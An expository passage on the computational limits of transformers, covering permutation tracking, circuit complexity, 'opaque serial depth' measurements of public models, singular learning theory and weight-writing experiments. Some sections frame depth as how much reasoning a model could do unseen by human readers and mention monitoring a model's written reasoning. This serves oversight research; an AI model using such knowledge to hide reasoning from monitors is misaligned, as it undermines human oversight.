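*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses a task with permutations as a simple model of keeping track of a situation that changes step by step. The task is to read a list of n permutations and find the single permutation that has the same effect as the whole list. For example, suppose five objects start in the order A B C D E. The permutation 42315 puts the object from place 4 in the first place and the object from place 1 in the fourth, which gives D B C A E. Next, 21345 swaps the first two objects, giving B D C A E. Then 23451 moves the first object to the end and every other object one place to the left, giving D C A E B. The single permutation 43152 has the same effect as all three.

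This is easy for a program with a loop. It stores the current arrangement, which takes only seven bits because there are 120 possibilities, and updates it once for each permutation in the list. It is faster to combine neighbouring pairs in parallel, which reduces eight permutations to four, then two, then one. That takes three rounds, and a list of a thousand takes ten. But the number of rounds grows with log n, while a network of fixed depth has to handle every n with the same number of layers.

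The relevant class is NC¹, which contains TC⁰. It consists of the yes/no problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve in depth proportional to log n when each gate takes at most two inputs. A yes/no version of the permutation task, which *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) defines formally, is to decide whether the whole list returns every object to its starting place. Barrington proved in the 1980s that this task is complete for NC¹, as the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) explains. This means that a very shallow circuit can translate any problem in NC¹ into a list of permutations of five objects.

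If constant-depth threshold circuits could compose permutation lists of every length, they could therefore solve every problem in NC¹, and TC⁰ would equal NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it. Unless they are equal, no setting of the weights lets a fixed-depth transformer correctly compose lists of five-object permutations of every length in one pass.

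Experiments with trained networks fit this result but do not confirm it. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) used the 60 permutations of five objects that can be made with an even number of swaps, for which the same theorem holds. Transformers needed more layers for longer lists of these permutations. A recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each item to the next, needed only one layer for long lists. The experimenters point out that the transformers would have behaved the same way if a constant-depth solution existed but was hard to learn.

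### Why parity is not an example

Parity is the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A threshold circuit solves it in constant depth, even though it looks like the same kind of problem, with each 1 standing for a swap of two objects and each 0 for leaving them alone. For each odd number k, one gate tests whether at least k bits are 1 and another tests whether at most k are. An AND gate joins each pair and outputs 1 if exactly k bits are 1, and a final OR gate outputs 1 if any AND gate does. The depth is three whatever the string's length, so parity is in TC⁰.

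Polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits that have only AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute parity. Those circuits correspond to transformers with a restricted kind of attention, which is why parity appears in some proofs about what transformers cannot do.

Showing that the problem is in TC⁰ would not guarantee that a transformer can solve it, because Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem is only an upper bound. But *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) cites a separate result showing that constant-depth transformers can simulate any process whose steps form a solvable group. Roughly, a group is solvable if it can be built in stages from groups in which the order of operations doesn't matter. When order doesn't matter, it is enough to count how often each operation occurs, which threshold gates can do. The group of permutations of two, three or four objects is solvable, but the group of permutations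 of five is not.

### Letting depth grow with log n

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) examines how much extra depth would remove the limit, using transformers that repeat a block of middle layers about log n times with the same weights each time. For any regular language, one such network with fixed weights can recognise strings of every length. A regular language is a set of strings that a program with a fixed amount of memory can recognise by reading each symbol once, as in the yes/no permutation task. Repeated layers can also solve graph connectivity, the question of whether a path joins two points in a network of points and lines. If depth stays fixed and the layers are widened instead, the width needed for these problems must grow faster than any power of n, under the usual conjectures.

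Graph connectivity is harder than composing permutations, and its limits depend on different conjectures. According to *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), all known methods for sparse graphs need about log n rounds on a standard model of parallel computers with limited memory. Researchers now assume that no faster method exists and derive other lower bounds from that assumption.

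A network that repeats a block a fixed number of times is a deeper ordinary network in which some layers have identical weights. The result on growing depth therefore also has implications for ordinary networks with bounded inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough to determine connectivity on graphs with up to 128 points, and 80 layers on graphs with up to 2.1 billion. Each doubling of the number of points adds two layers. They also trained transformers on regular languages and found that the depth needed for successful training closely followed the theory.

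### What the theorems leave open for one network

It makes no sense to ask whether one finite network is "in TC⁰". The theorems concern what happens as the input length n grows without limit, but an actual network has a longest permitted input, so it computes one finite function. Any finite yes/no function can be computed by a circuit only three levels deep that lists every input with the answer yes, provided the circuit can be as large as needed.

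Merrill and Sabharwal warned in 2022 that their limits apply only to large enough inputs and that a transformer might easily solve the same problems on small ones. They also noted that the limits concern exact solutions, although some extend to approximate ones. The bounded-optimal weight setting may therefore score 100% if all the lists of permutations are short enough for the network's depth. It will score less if longer lists are common, but we can't work out how much less from the theorems.

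Results on graph connectivity fit this. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reports earlier findings that leading language models were almost perfect on small graphs, while transformers had more trouble learning the task as graphs grew. We cannot tell from such tests whether the loss of accuracy comes from the machine or from the weights that training found.

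### Measuring serial depth

For one finite network, it is more useful to ask how many operations it can perform in sequence. Counting layers gives only a rough answer, because architectures differ in what they put into a layer. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) instead count basic operations to find out how much reasoning a language model could do without writing any of it where a person could read it.

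The gates in their circuits handle numbers, not bits. A gate can combine two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, or apply a function to a single number. The serial depth of a network with weights θ is

Depth(f_θ) = the smallest depth of any circuit that computes f_θ

where the circuit's size must not exceed some fixed power of the number of weights. The size limit excludes circuits that are merely giant tables of answers. Since no gate takes more than two numbers, adding m numbers requires a tree of gates with log₂ m levels, rounded up. A threshold gate, by contrast, takes any number of inputs in one step. A transformer whose depth is constant in the theory of TC⁰ therefore has a serial depth that grows slowly with the length of the text.

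Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two middle layers of four units each, and one output:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces negative results with zero, which takes 2 steps.
- The second layer multiplies (1 step), adds four products (2 steps) and replaces negative results with zero (1 step), which takes 4 steps.
- The output multiplies (1 step) and adds four products (2 steps), which takes 3 steps.

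The total is 9, which is an upper bound because a different circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues report upper bounds for large networks too.

They did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of Google models with public weights. For the smallest model, with about 1 billion weights, the bound is 4,370 + 8·log₂T steps, where T is the number of tokens. This comes to 4,490 at the model's maximum length. The bounds are 6,206 for the 4-billion model, 8,754 for the 12-billion model and 11,662 for the 27-billion model. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to 20 steps.

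Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote software that calculates a bound in seconds, though its bounds are about 28% higher than their own. The software needs only the architecture, so its bound holds for every program in L_M. An individual program can have a much smaller depth. For example, if the last layer's weights make the output constant, the function needs no calculation, yet its forward pass takes as long as any other. The software gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture of experts with 11 billion weights active per token, and 11,268 for the Gemma model with 12 billion weights. This suggests that mixtures of experts are shallower, although the two models also differ in width and number of layers.

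### How deep are current models?

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) extended these measurements to many models with public weights. It allows a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values and limits a circuit to 10²⁶ gates. With this more generous definition and some careful rearrangement, the bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model falls from 4,490 to 1,954. Because the bound for the same network can change this much, depth figures are comparable only if they follow the same rules.

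For a standard transformer with L layers, layers of width w and a text of T tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L · (4·log₂w + log₂T + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. Most of the depth comes from adding up long lists of products, which is why the width and the length appear only as logarithms. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 26 layers of width 1,152 and accepts 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed figure. Doubling the width would add four steps per layer, while doubling the number of layers would double the whole depth.

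Depth has grown slowly by this measure. No model that has public weights and writes out its reasoning has a depth above 17,000. Across models, depth rises roughly as the number of active weights to the power 0.26, so a model with ten times as many active weights is about 1.8 times as deep. Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to double every three to four years if training budgets keep growing at their historical rate.

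Two recent models are unusually deep for their number of layers. Kimi-K3 gets more depth per layer by replacing some standard attention with an operation that processes the text more sequentially. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, each with two normalisation routines of 100 steps, which add 12,200 steps in total. Each routine handles only 16 numbers and uses no weights. Sheffield and colleagues regard counting these steps as a flaw in their measure, since the steps cannot do much reasoning. Some tasks require a long chain of operations, but the chain's length does not show how much useful work it can do.

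When a model's architecture is secret, outsiders have to rely on what the developer discloses. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the "depth of the computation graph" of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He appears to have said this during a public dispute in early September 2026. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki responded on X after *The Information* revealed that part of Astra runs the same layers several times within a pass, and it quotes his remarks on monitoring the model's written reasoning. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* quotes the sentence about depth and explains it with a four-layer network that runs its second and third layers three times. A signal in that network passes through eight layers,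 so the network is as deep as an ordinary one with eight.

If the number of repetitions is fixed, such a network still gives every weight setting the same run time and the same upper limit on depth. We can't work out that limit from Pachocki's statement, because OpenAI never published the number of layers in GPT-4 and Astral Codex Ten's figures are guesses. Depth could also have changed a lot recently and still be "within a factor of two". Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

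### What models can solve without written steps

Tests of finished models show how much some weight settings achieve within these depths. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* compares Astra with GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, on 37 sets of tasks that have to be answered without a chain of thought. In 31 of them the answer is a single token, so the model has no room to write intermediate steps. The other six require longer answers. These are some of the single-token results, as percentages of correct answers:

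| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 100 |
| Chained look-ups | 63 | 100 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1 | 55 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points. It made no mistakes on chains of up to ten look-ups, where each result is needed to find the next. This is a direct but modest measure of how much it can do in sequence within one pass. The number puzzles remained difficult.

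The same study converts the scores into a time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. This conversion is much less reliable than the scores. Astra got at least 98% on ten sets, so the fitted curve put almost no upper limit on its horizon. The experimenters therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered their estimate of Astra's horizon from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. The figure for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes. One commenter objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail such tasks, and that the data support only a horizon "somewhere north of 8 minutes".

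In the notation of bounded optimality, each score is V(l, M, E), where l is the weights that OpenAI's training found. The best weights for Astra's architecture must therefore solve at least 77% of the competition problems in one pass. No theorem gives a useful upper limit for problems of this length, so we don't know how far Astra falls short of l_opt. The scores also don't show why Astra improved on GPT-5.5, because both the architecture and the weights may have changed. The same improvement could come from a better program on the same machine or an equally good program on a deeper machine. A correct answer doesn't show that the network worked it out, since weights can also store answers.

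In a further experiment on Astra, the experimenters appended meaningless counting tokens (1, 2, 3, and so on) to the questions. Adding 500 of them raised accuracy on competition mathematics by 12.4 percentage points, although adding ten lowered accuracy by 14.2 points on one set of questions about strategic scheming. The tokens contain no intermediate results and add very little serial depth to a standard transformer, but they give the network more positions at which it can calculate in parallel. At least on the mathematics problems, Astra seems to have been limited by too little parallel computation as well as, or instead of, too few consecutive steps.

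## Is the space of weights the space of programs?

If each setting of the weights is a program, a network with N weights of b bits each has 2^(bN) programs. For the small network with 26 weights, stored at 16 bits each, that is 2^416, or about 10^125. Nobody could search that many, but because the number is finite, a best one must exist.

Textbooks usually treat weights as real numbers, in which case a best setting is not guaranteed to exist. For example, a network might have a single weight w and give the correct answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)). If utility is the logarithm of that probability, every increase in w raises utility, so there is no best setting. With 16-bit weights, w has a largest permitted value, so there is a best setting.

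If weights are real numbers, a single weight can also hold far too much information. In the 1990s, Siegelmann and Sontag proved that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. As Goel, Kakade and colleagues explain in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* (2022), the proof stores the entire tape in one rational number, which takes an enormous number of bits. The digits of an irrational weight could even list whether each possible computer program ever stops, and no algorithm can compute that list. A network with such a weight would be a "program" that no physical machine could store.

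The number format and the rounding rules therefore belong to the machine. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* reports that switching part of the calculation to slightly coarser arithmetic changed the decisions of 11 of the 60 networks tested, even though their weights stayed the same.

### Many settings, one function

Different settings often compute the same function. Consider a network with one input x and three hidden units that apply tanh, an S-shaped function, to a weighted input:

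f(x) = v₁·tanh(w₁x + b₁) + v₂·tanh(w₂x + b₂) + v₃·tanh(w₃x + b₃)

The three terms can stand in any order, which gives 3! = 6 settings with the same sum. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of w₁, b₁ and v₁ together leaves the first term unchanged. The same is true of the other two terms, which multiplies the number of settings by 2³ = 8. A typical function of this form therefore has 48 settings. With ten hidden units, the number is 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion.

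On a real chip, the reordered versions may differ in the last digit of their output because rounding depends on the order of addition, but the sign changes leave the output exactly the same.

Networks that replace negative results with zero have a scaling symmetry instead of the sign symmetry. Doubling the weights and the added number that feed into a unit, and halving the weights that lead out of it, doesn't change the function unless a number leaves the range that the format can store. Many more settings compute the same function when part of the network is switched off. If both weights that lead out of one middle unit in the 26-weight network are zero, the three weights and the added number that feed into that unit have no effect. These four numbers occupy 64 bits, so at least 2^64 settings compute the same function.

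The definition of bounded optimality still works when several programs produce the same behaviour. In the three-bit machine described earlier, four of the eight programs repeat the previous percept, and all four are optimal. But 2^(bN) is only an upper limit on the number of different behaviours in Feasible(M), and nobody knows how much smaller the actual number is for a large network.

### Weights, algorithm and function

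Many researchers who study the insides of neural networks use "program" to mean the algorithm that the weights carry out, as distinct from both the weights and the function they compute. The architecture is like a configurable chip, a grid of logic components that an engineer connects into a particular circuit by loading a string of bits. The weights are like the string of bits, and the algorithm is like the circuit. Every string has the same length, but some produce simple circuits that leave most of the grid idle and others produce complicated ones. Two different circuits can also compute the same function.

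Addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 112, shows why people want the middle term. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. Researchers trained a small transformer on about 30% of them. It soon answered all of those correctly and did no better than chance on the rest. After much more training it suddenly got the rest right too. When researchers examined the weights, they found that the network now placed each number at an angle on a circle and added angles. It scored each candidate answer c by

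cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for several values of k. This is largest when c is the correct sum.

The weights of a large enough network could also store all 12,769 answers as a table. The table and the circle method are different algorithms, but they compute the same function on these inputs.

A common objection is that this use of "program" is confusing, because in information theory a program is any string that makes a fixed interpreter compute a function, so a list of weights already qualifies. Critics add that success on new inputs depends only on the function, so a table and a method that agree on every input are equally good. Defenders of "program" as a middle term between weights and function reply that the difference matters during training. The table and the method have the same loss, but small changes to their weights have different effects, so gradient descent can move from each to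 different places.

Both points are right, and bounded optimality is consistent with the objector's view of what to rank, because a program l affects V(l, M, E) only through the agent function Agent(l, M). Two weight settings that produce the same actions at the same times therefore have equal value. This is true of the table and the circle method when they run in the same dense architecture, where every setting takes equally long, so if one is bounded-optimal, the other is too.

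Settings also tie if they differ only on inputs that never occur. If E contains only the 30% of pairs used in training, for example, the early memorising network ties with the later one. If all pairs are equally likely, the memorising network scores about 31% and loses.

On a different machine, the choice between two algorithms for the same function can affect what the agent does and when. On a chip that runs arbitrary code, for example, a table look-up and a calculation with angles take different amounts of time. If the agent keeps adjusting its own weights while it acts, two settings that start with the same function can later behave differently, so their agent functions over the whole history differ.

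The definition does not need to identify algorithms, which is fortunate, because there is no accepted way to do so. One can change the weights smoothly from a setting that clearly uses one method to one that clearly uses another, and no point in between obviously marks the switch.

### Networks that stop themselves

Some theorists have tried to make weights behave more like ordinary programs. Conventional programs vary in length and control when they stop, while every weight setting of a dense network has the same length, bN bits, and runs for the same time. *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2012) presents recurrent networks designed to remove both differences.

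Most of his units are either on or off. A signal spreads from the input units along connections with nonzero weights, and each use of a connection adds to a running total of time. The computation ends when a special halt unit switches on or the total exceeds a limit. The software lists the connections used at least once, and the program consists only of their weights. No program that halts is the beginning of another, so nothing outside the program has to mark where it ends.

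In such a network, the weights determine the run time as well as the answer. Two settings of the weights that always give the same answer can have different values if one activates fewer connections, so the penalty c·t_i in Russell and Subramanian's Theorem 2 again affects the ranking. But the saving depends on the interpreter. Ordinary software multiplies whole tables of weights, including those that make no difference, so each step would take equally long with either setting. Schmidhuber's list also depends on the input. If an experimenter cannot reset the environment and replay an episode exactly, the inputs have to count as part of the program.

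### Singular learning theory

A different approach keeps all the weights and measures how much of the space of settings produces each behaviour. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which describes this for models in which many settings give the same result.

If a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and the desired output is always 0, its error is proportional to (ab)². The network is perfect when a = 0 or b = 0, so on a graph with a on one axis and b on the other, the perfect settings form a cross. A model whose error is a² + b² has only one perfect setting, a = b = 0.

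Let a and b range from −1 to 1, and let a setting count as good if its error is below 0.0001. For the first model, the good settings are those with |ab| < 0.01, which cover about 5.6% of the square. For the second, they fill a circle of radius 0.01, which covers about 0.008% of the square. The two models have the same number of weights, but a setting picked at random is about 700 times as likely to be good for the first.

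The theory measures this with a number called the learning coefficient, λ. As the permitted error ε shrinks, the share of settings with an error below ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ. A model with d weights and a single, isolated solution has λ = d/2, so the second model has λ = 1. The first has λ = 1/2, as if it had only one weight. (The point where the arms of the cross meet is a singularity, which gives the theory its name.)

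The coefficient affects Bayesian learning, which starts with a probability for every setting and raises or lowers it according to how well the setting fits the data. After n examples, the learner favours the region of weight space with the lowest value of approximately

n·L + λ·ln n

where L is the average loss in that region. Suppose a crude solution has L = 0.02 and λ = 3, while an exact one has L = 0 and λ = 8. The crude solution is ahead until there are about 1,900 examples, and then the exact one takes over.

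Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, applied this theory to Turing machines to connect λ with the length of a program. A Turing machine has a table of rules that gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move for each combination of internal state and tape symbol. Because these tables are discrete and cannot be changed smoothly, Clift and colleagues replaced each entry with a probability distribution over the possible entries. Each time the machine uses an entry, it draws one at random from that distribution. Ordinary programs are the corners of the resulting continuous space, where every probability is 0 or 1.

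One of Clift and colleagues' test problems was to decide whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. The machine had three symbols and two states, which gives six combinations of symbol and state. Each combination needs five free numbers (two for the symbol to write, one for the next state and two for the direction), so there are 30 in total. They found a solution at which 14 of the 30 can vary without affecting the result, so λ is at most (30 − 14)/2 = 8, whereas an isolated solution would have λ = 15. Their estimates of λ from random sampling ranged from 3.2 to 8.1, with standard deviations as large as 3.5. They presented these as rough figures that were consistent with the theory.

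They also proved a general limit. If the machine provides s symbols and q states, and k is the smallest product of symbols and states that any exact program for the task uses, then

λ ≤ ½(s + q)·k

Short programs therefore have small learning coefficients. The limit can be loose. If a program needs all three symbols and both states, the limit for the example above is 15, which is no better than the value for an isolated solution.

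Clift and colleagues point out that neural networks are singular too, because many weight settings produce the same function. This supports the idea that a network's weight space resembles a space of programs in which simple programs take up more room. It does not show which program has the highest value. In the case with 1,900 examples, the crude solution is easier to find, but it is not bounded-optimal if the exact one runs on the same machine in the same time.

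### From program length to volume

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) makes the correspondence between volume and length more exact. It starts from Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that averages over all computer programs, giving more weight to those that are short and have predicted well. If a program of length C generates the data, the method's total error over any number of predictions exceeds the unavoidable error by at most C bits.

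No computer can run Solomonoff induction, so Bushnaq first limits the programs to a fixed length, memory and number of steps. The limited method predicts as well as any program that it includes, apart from a one-time cost equal to that program's length. He then replaces programs with weight settings. For a Bayesian learner that makes n predictions, and for any setting w* that one cares to compare it with,

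total error ≤ C(w*, ε) + n·ε + total error of w*

Here C(w*, ε) is −log₂ of the share of weight space in which the network's predictions stay within ε of those of w* on every possible input. If that share is 2^(−1000), C is 1,000 bits, counted only once, which averages to a thousandth of a bit per prediction over a million predictions. The result holds even if new data do not resemble the old.

The same calculation works for a network with N weights of b bits each. If k settings of the weights compute exactly the same function, then C = bN − log₂k. For a function that leaves one middle unit of the 26-weight network unused, C is therefore at least 64 bits below the full 416. Although all settings have the same length, a function computed by many of them has a low C, like a function with a short program.

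Like bounded optimality, this bound compares the learner with every program in a fixed set. However, the learner is not in that set, because it averages the predictions of all 2^(bN) settings of the weights, while a trained network is one setting. A machine that can run one setting usually cannot run the average.

Bushnaq also asks whether learning with a network is much like learning with a different programming language. He expects that an ordinary computer can simulate any network with a modest increase in description length. The reverse, that a network can simulate an ordinary computer with a modest increase, is probably false for arbitrary architectures, since his definition of a network is broad enough to include families of polynomials. He could not prove the reverse even for transformers that write out intermediate steps, because he could not find a way to stop unused weights from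 interfering with the calculation regardless of their values.

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, defined a small programming language with loops, conditions and basic arithmetic, and showed how to convert its programs into feed-forward networks. A short program becomes a network with a short description, because the description can give a repeated pattern of weights once, with a count. They proved that if a short program generated the data, then among the networks that fit the examples, the one with the shortest description will probably be right about new examples too.

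For instance, suppose the examples are n random numbers between 1 and N, each labelled as prime or not. The shortest network that fits them has an error rate of order (ln N)/n. Always answering "not prime" is wrong only about 1/ln N of the time, so the result is informative once n is much larger than (ln N)². Nobody has to supply a method for testing primes. But the theorem assumes that someone has found the shortest network, and it gives no practical way to find it.

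### Settings that training does not find

The right setting of a network's weights can exist and still be hard to find, as parity shows. Suppose each example is a string of d bits, and its label says whether an unknown subset of the bits contains an odd number of 1s. A network with one hidden layer can compute any yes/no function of d bits, so for every subset there is a setting that gives the right labels. Gradient descent struggles to find it, even when the example strings are random. But a conventional algorithm can solve the problem easily. Each example is an equation about which bits are in the subset, so Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, can find the subset from a number of examples proportional to d.

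Goel and colleagues asked whether a network could discover such a learning algorithm by itself. They called a learning method Turing-optimal if it does almost as well as the best learner that can be written as a short program and runs in a reasonable time. With high probability, its error must be at most ε higher than that learner's, given a moderately larger set of examples.

This standard compares a learner with other learners. Goel and colleagues don't compare the result with the best possible network because, under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient learning algorithm can always match the best network of moderate size. So l_opt can exist in L_M even when no efficient procedure can find it from examples.

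They then described an architecture that meets their standard. It repeats one small block of weights across a very wide and deep network, which may have trillions of units but only a handful of different weights. Any short learning program corresponds to some setting of this block. Because the block is small, random starting weights have a fixed chance of being a suitable setting, however large the dataset. The procedure tries many starting points and keeps the one that does best on examples set aside for testing. Gradient descent only helps to store the training examples in some additional layers.

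Goel and colleagues say that the constants are much too large for practical use. If a suitable block required 100 particular bits, finding it would take about 2^100 attempts. Still, the result makes it hard to say which settings training can reach, because plain gradient descent may fail on parity while gradient descent with enough restarts succeeds on a suitable architecture.

### Writing the weights directly

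*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* tests this difference on networks of a practical size. Its authors used 20 families of unpublished games. A language model read the code that runs each game, with the later test levels removed, and had to supply all 57,289 weights of a fixed network. It could not train the network or search for weights, though it could revise its answer up to three times after seeing how the network had failed. The experimenters also trained the same network by several standard methods. These are the percentages of games completed, averaged over the 20 families:

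| Source of the weights | Levels shown | Held-out levels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, the best writer | 80 | 56 |
| Training to imitate an exact planner | 95 | 11 |
| Training to imitate a writer's Python program | 92 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning (trial and error) | 47 | 8 |
| Training to imitate the planner on all levels | 94 | 90 |

The last row shows that good settings exist for the held-out levels and that gradient descent can find them when trained on those levels. It measures the network's capacity rather than its performance on unfamiliar levels. It also shows that Astra's weights were not optimal for these levels. Across the four strongest writers, 145 of 240 attempts stayed below 50%. The network could do much better, so these low scores were mostly due to the writers' failure to find good settings.

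The ranking reversed when the experimenters made a small change to the games, permuting their colours. The network in the last row fell from 90% to 26%, but Astra's networks did no worse, because Astra had written weights that detect objects whatever their colour. Astra could tell from the code that colours would vary, since the code included several visual versions of each game. The training runs had only 15 to 30 starting positions per family and the situations that followed from them. The comparison therefore mainly reflects a difference in information, as the experimenters say, and does not show that writing weights is a better method than learning them.

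The written weights also differ from trained ones. When the writers could choose the layout too, 93% of their networks' weights were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. The experimenters trained Astra's layouts from ordinary random weights. These networks completed 1% of the held-out levels, while the same layouts with Astra's weights completed 89%. Many gave gradient descent no direction to follow at the start, and others became unstable. Longer or different training might do better.

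Training can lose a good written setting even when it starts from one. In one test on the fixed network, randomly changing the weights by about one ten-millionth of their typical size reduced success from 51% to 31%. The first stage of reinforcement learning reduced it to 4%, and a random change as large as the one made by that stage was about as harmful. In terms of singular learning theory, this suggests that such solutions occupy very little of the weight space around them. Two of three writers could produce much sturdier weights on request, but reinforcement learning then made larger changes and still destroyed most of the weights' success.

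The study also compares networks with conventional programs. With a free layout, the four main writers' networks completed 79% of held-out levels on average, against 42% with the fixed layout. The experimenters used two controls to find out why:

- In control A, writers used the new network language but had to keep the old layout. This changed the result by only 1 percentage point.
- In control B, writers could choose any layout but use only the old network's operations. Their networks did 29 points better than in control A.

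The additional operations accounted for another 6 points. Size was not the reason for the improvement, since 152 of the 239 free networks used no more weights or arithmetic than the fixed one, and those 152 completed 80%.

Programs under the same limits on loops and arithmetic completed 91%, and programs without those limits completed 99%. The first figure suggests that having to express a solution as a network lowers completion by about 11 points. But the comparison may have favored the programs, which had more operations available and no limit on the number of steps in their layout. It may also have favored the networks, because only their instructions included a complete worked example. Unrestricted Python programs were faster, taking 0.8 milliseconds per move, compared with 36 milliseconds for the free networks on a single processor thread. If the machine is the processor, none of these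 networks is a serious candidate for the optimum.

### Restricting L_M to what training can reach

Someone might object that it is unfair to compare a trained network with settings that its training could never have produced. The obvious remedy is to remove those settings from L_M. Let A be a training procedure, D its data and R the set of random starting points that it may use. The reachable settings are then

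Reach(A, D, R) = { the weights that A returns from D and r, for some r in R }

If L_M is this set, the bounded-optimal program is the best of the trained networks. If R contains a single starting point, the trained network is the only member of L_M, so it is optimal by definition.

If we treat each row of the table as one program, whether a network is optimal depends on this choice. If L_M contains every setting of the 57,289 weights, the network that completes 11% of held-out levels is not optimal, because other settings complete 56% and 90%. If L_M contains only the three networks that learned from the levels shown, the same network is optimal. If D may then include the held-out levels, it is again not optimal, although its behaviour is identical in all three cases.

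Limiting the amount of computation instead of listing particular runs doesn't solve the problem, because any setting w* is reachable by a run that starts at w* and takes no steps. To exclude such runs, one has to say which starting points are allowed, and the algorithm and the data have to be restricted too. These choices describe the developer's situation rather than the device that runs the finished network, so two developers with identical networks on identical chips could get different verdicts.

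Reachability does matter when we judge the training procedure. The program is then the learning algorithm, the machine is the computer that runs it, and the trained network is its output. Turing-optimality is a standard of this kind. To judge the network itself, it is more informative to measure its shortfall from the best program in a fixed language, as Russell and Subramanian do. If the language consists of every setting of the 57,289 weights, the network that learned from the levels shown falls short by at least 79 percentage points on the held-out levels.

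## What changes when the network may take many steps before it answers?

Language models usually run many forward passes before they answer, with software adding a token to the text after each one. The machine that runs the weights is therefore larger than the network architecture, and a full description of it has to specify:

- the network architecture and number format, as before;
- the rule for choosing a token from the probabilities that a pass produces;
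- the context window, which is the longest text that a pass can read;
- the token cap B, the largest number of tokens that the model may write before it must answer;
- the stopping rule, which says when the writing ends and which part of the text counts as the answer.

A program is still one setting of the weights, θ. Let f_θ(x) be the token that the software picks after a pass over the text x. The machine starts with the prompt x₀ and repeats

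x_(t+1) = x_t · f_θ(x_t)

where the dot means "followed by". It stops when f_θ returns a designated stop token, or when it has written B tokens. In Russell and Subramanian's formula M: L_M × I × O → I × A, the internal state is the text so far, and the action is null until the machine stops. The KV cache only saves time, since the machine could recalculate it from the text.

Letting the machine run many passes instead of one doesn't change which settings of the weights L_M contains, but it changes Agent(l, M) for most of them. For example, one setting might combine a list of permutations of five objects by working through the list one permutation at a time and writing down each intermediate arrangement. With one pass, its answer is the first arrangement it writes, which for a random list of two or more permutations is correct with probability 1/120. With enough passes, the same weights can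 be right every time.

The rule for choosing tokens can matter as much as the number of passes. Suppose a setting gives the correct next token a probability of 0.99 at each of 100 steps, and a single wrong token ruins the answer. A machine that always picks the most probable token gets every answer right, while one that samples tokens according to their probabilities is right 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the time.

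### Writing a running state and reading it back

Here is a run on a list of eight permutations. The objects start in the order A B C D E, and each arrangement is a single token.

| Pass | Permutation read from the list | Arrangement read from the text | Arrangement written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42315 | ABCDE | DBCAE |
| 2 | 21345 | DBCAE | BDCAE |
| 3 | 23451 | BDCAE | DCAEB |
| 4 | 13245 | DCAEB | DACEB |
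| 5 | 54321 | DACEB | BECAD |
| 6 | 31245 | BECAD | CBEAD |
| 7 | 12354 | CBEAD | CBEDA |
| 8 | 23451 | CBEDA | BEDAC |

On the ninth pass the network writes the stop token, and the answer is BEDAC. On each pass, the network finds one permutation and one arrangement and combines them. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible combinations, whether the list has eight permutations or eight hundred.

The network has to write the arrangement down because of how information moves through a transformer. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that only higher layers can read a result computed in a given layer, even during later passes. In a 30-layer network, only the ten layers above layer 20 can use a result computed there. If the network writes the result out as a token, the token goes back in at the bottom, and the next pass can apply all 30 layers to it.

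With a cap of four tokens, the weights in the table reach only DACEB and fail. Different weights could process two permutations per pass and write BDCAE, DACEB, CBEAD and BEDAC. They would have to handle 120³, or about 1.7 million, combinations in each pass, which may take more layers or units than the architecture has. The bounded-optimal weights can therefore change with B even if nothing else about the machine does.

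### How much can a network compute in a given number of steps?

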